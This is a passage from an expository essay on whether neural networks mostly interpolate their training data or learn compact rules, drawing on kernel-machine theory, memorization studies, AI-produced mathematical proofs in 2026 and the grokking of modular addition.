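where ∇y(x) lists how much the output for x would change with each weight, and the integral runs over the whole of training.

In the proof, a training step on example xᵢ moves the weights along the gradient at xᵢ. This changes the output for x in proportion to the dot product of the gradients at x and xᵢ, so examples with similar gradients affect each other's outputs most. The sum of all these changes is the difference between the final model and the initial model, b. The coefficient aᵢ is an average, over training, of how sensitive the loss was to the output for example i.

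Domingos concludes that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and doubts that deep learning works by discovering new representations. But the theorem behind this conclusion also covers networks that follow a rule, so it isn't strong support for the argument against compact rules.

Take the absolute-value network again, with its hidden units fixed and its two output weights starting at zero. The gradient for an input x is the pair of hidden activations, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The similarity of two inputs is therefore their product if they have the same sign and zero otherwise, apart from a constant factor. After training on the single example "input −3, correct answer 3", the network is exactly a kernel machine with one stored example. For a negative x its output is

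⅓ × (−3) × x = |x|.

It gives 1,000 for −1,000. "Compare the input with −3" and "flip the sign of negative inputs" describe the same computation. The comparison is not local in any ordinary sense, because the kernel assigns −1,000 a much higher similarity to −3 than it assigns −4. Domingos similarly observes that the peaks of a sine wave can be far apart as inputs but close together in gradient space.

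The theorem is harder to interpret for deeper networks. In an ordinary kernel machine the coefficients are fixed after training, but here, as Domingos acknowledges, both aᵢ and b depend on the test input x. If the coefficients could vary freely with x, the formula could express any function, because one could choose a training example x₁ with K(x, x₁) ≠ 0, set its coefficient to (desired output − b) / K(x, x₁), and set the others to zero. The training history constrains the actual coefficients, but the equation's form alone rules out very little.

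Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence "difficult to interpret". They give a version in which the coefficients don't depend on x, but then both the coefficients and the similarities change throughout training. The change in the network at each moment is exactly a kernel machine, and the finished network is the sum of many different kernel machines.

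A second difficulty is that the similarities change during training, so the kernel is itself learned. Researchers distinguish "lazy" training, in which the gradients hardly change and the kernel stays nearly fixed, from "rich" training, in which the network develops new features and the kernel changes with them. Simon and colleagues note that networks learn structured internal representations as well as fitting their data. A kernel computed from such a network includes whatever structure the network has learned. Calling the network a kernel machine therefore doesn't settle the question about rules, which becomes a question about the kernel.

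Courtois and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how little the theorem settles. A network had to fill in shapes, given only their outlines. In one dimension, a short algorithm does this by moving from left to right and switching between "outside" and "inside" at each mark. They built a network whose structure could carry out this algorithm and trained it on 10,000 rows of 128 pixels with ten marks each. When its layers were wide enough, it learned the correct algorithm. On 100,000 new rows with twenty marks each, its error was about 10⁻⁷.

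A version with extra layers did not learn the algorithm. Its error was about 10⁻³ on rows with ten marks and 10⁻² on rows with twenty. A standard image network, trained on two-dimensional shapes, reached almost 100% accuracy but failed on a shape much more complicated than its training examples. Gradient descent therefore found the algorithm only under favorable conditions, which supports Hasson and colleagues' view of what usually happens. But Domingos's formula is the same whether or not a network learns the algorithm.

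### What each meaning implies about rules

An input's position relative to the convex hull of the training data does not determine how a network processes it. The absolute-value network applies the same rule at 2.5, inside the hull, and at −1,000, far outside it. Convex-hull interpolation would support the no-rules premise only if networks always blended stored answers inside the hull. An input's being outside the hull is not evidence of a rule either, since a network can still compare an unusual image with the most similar training images.

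A model that fits its training data exactly can still contain rules. The regression model with 101 weights contains the rule "double the first feature", along with a hundred small weights that store the noise in two training answers. The rule alone predicts the model's output on new inputs to within about 0.1, although calculating the exact output requires the other weights too. Zero-error interpolation therefore implies the no-rules premise only if training selects solutions without any such rule, and a preference for simple solutions gives no reason to expect that.

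A network that predicts well only in-distribution may still have learned a rule, but the wrong one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) describes image classifiers that fail to recognize cows on a beach because they rely on the grassy background. It also uses a set of colored digits in which color predicts the label better than shape during training, but the relationship between color and label reverses in the test. A network that relies on color fails badly there, even though its rule can be stated in a few words. Failure on new kinds of data therefore shows that a network lacks the intended rule, but concluding that it has no compact rule requires a further assumption.

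Local interpolation comes closest to the no-rules premise, but a system that blends stored answers still needs a way to decide which examples are similar, and that similarity measure may contain the rule. The kernel of the absolute-value network treats positive and negative numbers separately, so it already contains most of the rule for absolute value. Some kernel machines that learn their own features can master modular addition, and some image generators recombine patches of their training images by a procedure short enough to write down. The no-rules premise therefore also requires that neither the similarity measure nor the blending method has a compact description. Testing this in a large network means examining the features that make two inputs similar.

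## Whether current models go beyond their training data

If networks only blend stored answers, they should fail on questions whose answers resemble nothing in their training data. Researchers can test this from a model's behavior alone. Several results in 2024 favored the premise that networks mostly interpolate. The mathematics that AI models produced in 2026 is much harder to reconcile with that premise, at least if "interpolate" is meant in its local sense.

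### Evidence from 2024

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared small language models with n-gram rules, which predict the next token from a few earlier ones. After "once upon a", for example, such a rule picks whichever token most often followed those words in the training data. Nguyen used a large set of these rules, including some that ignore parts of the context. The model's top choice matched that of the best-fitting rule for about 79% of predictions on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

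Nguyen found the best-fitting rule for each context by comparing each rule's prediction with the model's. So the result shows that some rule based on counts usually agrees with the model, but it doesn't explain how the model would select that rule.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 familiar grade-school math word problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models generally scored lower on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy more, by up to 65%. For example, one problem asked how many kiwis someone had picked over three days and mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five.

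A model that matches new problems to similar old ones would make this mistake, because remarks in school problems usually affect the answer. A model with a crude general rule, such as "subtract whatever the last sentence sets apart", would make it too. The errors show that the models lacked a sound method, but not which of these explanations is correct.

### Newer models on easy questions

Newer models make far fewer such mistakes, but still make some. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be consistently right across repeated runs and variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

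Occasional slips could account for most of this drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries.

Distance from the training data can't be the whole explanation either, because a model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Many of the remaining failures may therefore come from misreading the picture. The exam is good evidence that reliability is uneven, but it provides little evidence about how the models reach their correct answers.

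### The unit distance problem

Unsolved mathematical problems make a stricter test, because the training data can't contain the solution. Researchers still have to check that the problem is unsolved. In December 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, two enthusiasts posted what they took to be the first solution by a language model to an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within hours, someone found that Erdős had solved the problem in 1977.

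No such precedent exists for the unit distance problem. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each interior point has four neighbors at distance 1. With a spacing of ⅕ it has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5² puts eight diagonal neighbors at distance 1 too. Erdős chose the spacing so that the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better and that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

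OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model instead used numbers from more complicated systems called number fields. These numbers form a grid in a space with many dimensions, as many as the degree of the field, and the construction projects that grid onto the plane.

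*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine mathematicians, separates the known ideas in the proof from the new ones. Number theorists already knew how to build the fields it uses, had counted the relevant numbers within a single field, and had used a similar pigeonhole argument for another purpose. The proof was new in letting the degree of the fields grow without limit and in its two lemmas, which turn such fields into points with many unit distances. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* concludes that the model cleverly applied existing ideas but did not introduce a new technique. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, thought the proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas".

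Both descriptions are compatible with the details, but local interpolation does not obviously fit either. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose a single other number field and take more and more points from it. Every choice of field gives the same growth rate as Erdős's grid, so trying the obvious variations would not suggest that number fields help. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and increased the degree of the number field.

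Small examples are misleading too. Understanding AI shows an arrangement similar to the new construction that has 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. The new construction has more unit distances than the grid only when the number of points is very large. A system that blended the known arrangements, or the opinions of experts, would have favored the grid.

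The right people might still have found the result easily. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that the same group would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they did on the model's solution. According to Thomas Bloom, a person would have needed serious time for the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in number fields and a good knowledge of class field theory. Few people met all four conditions. This makes the achievement less mysterious, but a person who met them would also have had to do more than take an average of known answers.

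### The Unique Games Conjecture

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026, has a stronger claim to a new idea. The conjecture can be described using a large set of clocks, each showing a whole hour, and a list of constraints such as "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A". If all the constraints are compatible, setting one clock determines every clock linked to it. The conjecture states that, if the clocks have enough hours, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists where nearly all the constraints can hold together from lists where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

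Proofs in this area often use a code, which represents each possible value, here an hour, by a long string of bits. Testing a few bits can then reveal whether the string is a proper encoding. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes first impressions from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and that the code was neither of two established ones, the long code and the short code. The construction is recursive, meaning it uses smaller versions of itself.

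Moshkovitz found the use of earlier work much less clear. The paper relied on previous results without explaining why they applied despite known impossibility results, and many citations seemed irrelevant. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists had also made progress, and rushed out a milestone result when they heard rumors of the AI proof. A version of OpenAI's argument passed verification in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, but this check doesn't show which parts are new. Hardly anyone had understood the proof when Moshkovitz wrote, so the division between new and old was still a first impression.

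The new code matters because models had seemed unable to invent mathematical objects. In May 2026, François Charton of the company AxiomMath told Physics World that theory building was "completely out of reach right now" (*AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, 2026). A code is much smaller than a theory, but inventing one takes more than choosing among existing tools.

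### Counterexamples and general proofs

The unit distance result did not rule out the possibility that models mainly find counterexamples. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős right. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

The later results don't support this suspicion. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, and classifies most of the results as general proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong analysis, calls frontier AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems.

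Success on open problems does not show that models go beyond their training data in most of what they do, and the premise is only that networks *mostly* interpolate. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, and Leech and colleagues report that only 63% of those results were full solutions. Most of a model's everyday output is also much more ordinary than a proof.

### Is recombination still interpolation?

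A supporter of the direct-fit view can reply that the models recombined ideas from their training data, and that recombining is interpolation in a space of ideas. Mathematicians recognize their own ideas in the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. The trick turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer still calls the solutions deeply creative, and remarks that mathematicians are often said to have only a few tricks that they reuse.

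But blending answers is different from combining ideas. A weighted average of two stored answers lies between them. Combining ideas usually means applying one to the result of another, which can lead far from both. If "interpolation" includes this too, it is hard to say what the term excludes. Every formal proof in Lean combines a few kinds of permitted steps, so every theorem provable in Lean would count as interpolation.

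In the wider sense of recombining familiar steps, interpolation also gives no reason to expect that a network contains no rules. A person doing long division recombines familiar steps by following a compact rule, and a network could do the same.

Gowers's remarks suggest a version of the reply that evidence could refute. He proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by how much help an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient hint has k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

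2^k + t,

because an expert without the hint could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits leave 1,024 possibilities, while a hundred leave about 10³⁰. "Look for a counterexample" might count as one bit, or somewhat more if nearly everyone expects a proof. For the unit distance problem, Gowers guessed that the total was fairly short. In line with this, Understanding AI reports that GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, also disproved the conjecture when a mathematician gave it a small hint.

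On this version, models can combine familiar ideas only when a short hint would have been enough. A proof that needs many surprising hints would count against it. The Unique Games proof may be one, because it uses an unfamiliar code, but nobody has measured how long a hint it would need. Gowers himself expected AI to soon solve problems that would be difficult to dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

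### How familiar steps reach an unfamiliar result

Multiplication shows how a long calculation can go beyond the training data even if no single step does. djbinder recalls that people mocked language models a few years ago for failing to multiply reliably. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. But the school method reduces each product to 400 single-digit multiplications and some additions. A model that has learned the 10-by-10 multiplication table and writes down its intermediate results never has to multiply an unfamiliar pair of digits.

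Long chains are fragile unless something catches the errors. If each step is right 99% of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts. Now suppose a checker accepts every correct step and catches 99% of the wrong ones, which the model then redoes. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001,

and the whole chain is right about 90% of the time. The model needs only about ten extra attempts.

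The checker can be another copy of the model. Liam Price, an amateur who has solved Erdős problems with chatbots, gives each proposed solution to a fresh chatbot for criticism and repeats the process until the solution looks workable. Formal proof is more thorough because Lean checks every step. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). If just one line in a million were wrong, an unchecked proof of that length would contain about 17 errors.

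A checker can confirm that a step is correct, but not that it helps solve the problem. With 20 plausible moves at each of ten stages there are about 10¹³ paths, so a model also needs to judge which moves are worth trying. Interpolation could help by suggesting moves that worked in similar situations. Shankar read the model's written reasoning on the unit distance problem and saw it go quickly through many ideas, then work methodically once it reached the crucial one. Part of that idea was to fix the primes and vary the field, a change of perspective that Shankar calls familiar in some areas of number theory. So a step that was surprising in geometry could have been common in another area of mathematics.

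This is only a possible explanation, because the steps a model writes down may not match the steps of its computation. Gowers notes that a lot of additional thought might go on behind each written step. If so, a single step could involve more than interpolation.

If a model produces each token of a proof by interpolation, the finished proof can still go beyond interpolation. Long multiplication, for example, is a compact rule even if a model carries out every step by recalling a similar example. The model applies part of that rule by writing text and reading it back, so circuit methods that cover one token at a time could explain every step without explaining the procedure that connects them.

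## Memorization and generalization in the same network

A model that multiplies long numbers using memorized single-digit products relies partly on stored answers. If most of a network's behavior came from stored answers, an explanation could do little more than list them. Researchers have therefore measured how much networks memorize, how much memorization adds to their accuracy, and how separate it is from computation shared across many inputs.

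### How to measure memorization

Memorization means storing the answer to a particular training example in a way that does not carry over to other examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures it by leaving the example out. For an example i, with input xᵢ, the score is

mem(i) = P(right on xᵢ after training with i) − P(right on xᵢ after training without i).

The probabilities are taken over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. If 95% of networks trained with a photograph label it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do, the photograph scores 0.75. In the absolute-value network, the example −3 scores 0 because the network learns the same rule from the other ten examples. In a network that has stored random telephone numbers, each number scores close to 1.

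The absolute-value network fits all eleven of its examples and memorizes none, so zero-error interpolation is possible without memorization. Verbatim recall, where a model continues a training passage word for word, differs from both. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model can output the right answer to a sum it has never seen. They trained small language models on text without duplicates. With enough training text, the models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so generalization could account for all the completions. In some cases the reverse happened, and a statistical test could identify the training passages almost perfectly although the model could not reproduce any of them.

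Feldman's score can also miss memorization. If a famous speech occurs a thousand times in the training data, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so every copy scores about 0 even if the model can recite the speech. A low score isn't evidence that the network learned a rule, either. A network that averaged the answers to fifty nearly identical photographs would give the same answer if one of them were removed from the training data.

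### Networks can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether networks can memorize an entire dataset. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave every training image a random label. Then they trained standard networks on it with unchanged settings. A network with 1.65 million parameters gave these results:

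| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Random guessing would score 10% on new images. Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on the true labels, and the networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels, so it memorized most of them without reaching zero-error interpolation.

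Memorizing random labels takes little information per parameter. A random choice among ten labels contains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so memorizing the labels of 50,000 training images takes about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter.

The result rules out the explanation that networks generalize because training can reach only a limited set of functions. The same training also fits meaningless labels, so a perfect training score is not good evidence of accuracy on new images. Many researchers now attribute generalization to a preference for simple functions among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no known theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function with accuracy on new data. They add that simplicity depends on how one describes the function. For example, the curves sin(αx) have only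 one adjustable number, but for suitably placed points, α can be chosen to produce any pattern of positive and negative values. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that a network has found a short rule.

Networks have to memorize random labels, but true labels have patterns they can learn, so the experiment does not show that networks memorize when the labels are true. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training example, and their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. The networks had evidently learned the remaining pattern and memorized the exceptions. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that even networks trained on completely random labels learn properties of the images, which can help when they later train on new images with true labels.

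### Why storing rare cases can help

Feldman argues that accurate prediction can require memorization, which textbooks treat as the opposite of generalization. A class such as "bird" contains many types of picture, such as different species from different angles. A few types are common and many are rare. A network may be unable to label a rare type correctly until it has seen an example, and in a finite dataset many types occur exactly once. Some of these will appear again in the test data and others almost never will. Because a single example is not enough to determine which types will reappear, the best policy is to store every example that occurs once.

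Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures. A tenth of all pictures come from 100 rare types, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. Another tenth come from 1,000 very rare types, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The rest are common. A type with frequency p appears exactly once among n pictures with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which gives

- 100 × 0.37 ≈ 37 rare types seen once
- 1,000 × 0.09 ≈ 90 very rare types seen once.

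If the network always gets these types wrong unless it stores their labels, storing all 127 lowers the test error by 37 × 0.1% + 90 × 0.01% ≈ 4.6 percentage points. Ninety of the labels help very little, at 0.01 points each, but the network has no way to keep only the other 37.

Feldman proves a general version. Each once-seen example that a learner fails to fit adds, on average, τ₁ to its error, where

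τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a type drawn at random. This is the expected frequency of a type, given that it appeared once. In the example it is about 0.36/n. For 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common is proportional to 1/i) and 50,000 samples, it is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the samples are then the only one of their type, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

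The proof assumes that a stored label also improves predictions for other pictures of the same type, so the label carries over only to close look-alikes. This is local interpolation from a single example, and the long-tail argument is a reason to expect some of it in any accurate network.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much networks memorize. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and, for each image, compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. This avoided retraining without each example in turn, which would have taken millions of runs. On ImageNet, 32% of training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing an equally large random set.

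They also looked for pairs in which a memorized training image clearly affected how the network classified one test image. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 8.9% of the test images. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%, and overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the overall loss came from the affected images, as the long-tail argument predicts. The most influential pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so part of the effect comes from how people collected the data.

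Memorization is common in these networks, but it accounts for only a small part of their accuracy and is hard to isolate. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, on top of a representation learned from all the images, 38 training images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already placed the unusual images near others of their class. An interpretability researcher therefore can't expect to find the memorized cases stored separately in the last layer.

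### How much a language model can store

Morris and colleagues measure how much of a passage a model has memorized by how many bits it saves in compressing the passage, beyond those saved by general knowledge of the language. To measure a language model's capacity, they trained it on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contains 11 bits and the sequence contains 704. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of ¼, specifying the sequence takes only 2 more bits per token, or 128 in total, and the model has stored the other 576.

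As the number of sequences grew, the total amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

Later estimates vary with the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels in its transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter for one of its adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an existing model.

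On real text, models stored individual passages until the dataset exceeded their capacity. With still more data, they stored less about each passage and predicted new text better. Test error peaked, as in double descent, when the size of the data in bits reached the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that models generalize because, once they can no longer store every passage, they have to share information between passages. They call this change grokking, a word that usually refers to a delay in generalization during training.

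Current models are far beyond that point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about one bit for every 500 tokens. If the estimate holds at that size, the model has no room for a complete store of its training data, so it can't work by looking up the most similar passages in one. It could still interpolate among compressed summaries.

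*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., 2026) describes the training of language models as this kind of lossy compression, like a JPEG file that omits colors the eye barely notices. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the internal representations first gained information, then slowly lost details of the input that did not help predict the following text. The model keeps whatever helps prediction, which may be a rule, a summary or a stored fact. Even so, 3.6 gigabytes can hold the plain text of several thousand novels, so a model can generalize well and also contain a great deal that no one could summarize.

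### Removing memorization from the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorized material while leaving shared computation intact. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in some direction. For a single memorized example, the loss curves sharply in certain directions, because a small change along them destroys the memory. These directions differ from one example to the next, so they look flat when curvature is averaged over many examples, while shared directions still look curved. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one example in a thousand and 0 for the others has an average of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every example has an average of 1.

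Merullo and colleagues split the weights of three MLP blocks in OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, into components and removed those with the lowest average curvature. Before the edit, the model recited 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly. Afterwards it recited 3.4%. Its predictions of ordinary text also got somewhat worse. Other abilities changed by very different amounts:

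| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

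The clearest evidence that memorization and generalization coexist comes from an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Editing the trained network reduced the share of these images that it gave their random label from 82% to 3.5%, and raised the share that it gave their true label from 11% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network could already recognize most of the randomly labeled images, but the memorized labels had overridden its general method.

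The arithmetic result is more ambiguous, because averaging the curvature separates widely used components from rarely used ones, and an exact procedure for addition might also be rarely used. Merullo and colleagues say that the fragile components could be precise structure instead of memorized sums. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a related measure to image generators and finds that it can show that a model as a whole is memorizing, but not exactly when memorization began or how many copies of a particular image were in the training data.

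*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated how much each document in a sample of the training data had influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer. They often demonstrated a method in formulas or code, and the same documents tended to influence many problems of one type. This fits the sheep problem, where the edited model kept the method but got the sum wrong. But a document that demonstrates a method can influence a model that does not carry out that method internally.

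### Short retrieval, long contents

A stored fact in a network may have two parts, a simple mechanism that retrieves it and contents that no explanation can shorten. Similarly, a list of random telephone numbers can't be summarized, even though the instructions for looking one up fit in a sentence.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, 2025) looked for the retrieval mechanism in GPT-Neo-125m, a small language model. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model continued perfectly for 50 tokens, then shortened each prompt until the model left the memorized text. By patching activations between similar prompts on either side of this point, they found a circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, for starting a recitation, and one of only 14 for continuing it. Disrupting the larger circuit cut the share of correct memorized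 tokens from 97% to about 12%. The larger circuit also worked on computer code and web pages.

The circuits were much less successful at making the model recite other kinds of text. They also performed poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from matched prompts. Lasy and colleagues doubt that 14 connections are the whole mechanism, and suggest that a small trigger may start the recitation of text stored across the network. Some of the passages they used are formulaic, such as a wrestler's entry that continues "He competed at", so the model might have predicted parts of them from similar entries.

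A researcher might need only a few lines to explain how a model finds a country's capital, but would still have to list the capitals. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the fact that such lists can't be shortened to estimate the size of closed models from how many facts they can store. It cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. The length of a complete explanation therefore depends heavily on whether it has to include the facts.

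Memorized facts, such as the capitals of countries, are not evidence for the no-rules premise, because the premise is about networks that generalize. No rule would have let the model work out one capital from the others. If the model retrieves these facts with a short procedure, that counts slightly against the premise. But the facts support part of the argument's conclusion, because no compact explanation could predict the answers.

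Memorized arithmetic is almost the reverse. A rule exists, but a model that answers from a stored table doesn't use it, which supports the premise for that ability. The 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 need under 8 bits each, so at 3.6 bits per parameter the table fits in about 21,000 parameters. Yet "it has stored the addition table" is a short explanation that lets anyone predict every answer, and it is faithful if the model really does look the sums up. But a table can't account for correct answers to sums that were missing from the training data, so the model needs some other method for those.

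## Algorithms found in small networks

Small networks trained on arithmetic make it easiest to study how a network answers sums it has never seen, because a researcher can list every possible sum, leave some out of training and then inspect the whole network. The usual task is modular (wrap-around) addition. For example, 50 + 80 modulo 113 is 130 − 113 = 17.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in tables of operations such as addition and division. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 50 comes after 49. The networks could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it.

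When trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, the network got nearly all the training questions right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalized before 100,000 steps, and took almost a million to do equally well on the other half of the table. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization grokking.

The networks never generalized on some operations. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorized their training data and failed on the rest of the table, even when trained on 95% of it. They did not learn the short formula that generates the table.

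Delayed generalization, or grokking, also does not show that a network has found a rule. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Learning what a network does after it groks requires examining its internals.

### How a small transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on a random 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible questions (about 3,830) and tested it on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it answered nearly all the unseen questions correctly.

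The network places the numbers on circles, each like a dial with 113 marks. On a circle of frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves it k marks around the dial, so the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. This network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and takes three steps for each.

1. The embedding, which turns each symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb.
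2. The attention and MLP layers combine these by two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output layer gives every candidate answer c the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The network adds the scores from the five frequencies and picks the c with the highest total. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only if c equals a + b modulo 113.

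Take 50 + 80 at frequency 14. The number 50 is 14 × 50 = 700 marks around the dial, or six full turns and 22 marks, an angle of 70.1°. The number 80 is 1,120 marks around, or nine turns and 103 marks, an angle of 328.1°. Their cosines are 0.34 and 0.85, and their sines are 0.94 and −0.53. Step 2 gives

cos(w(a + b)) = 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79  
sin(w(a + b)) = 0.94 × 0.85 + 0.34 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.62.

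This is the point at 38.2°, or 12 marks. The number 17 is at the same place, since 14 × 17 = 238 is two turns and 12 marks, so it scores 1. But 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 marks fall just one mark short of a full turn. The other frequencies settle the near-tie:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
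| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

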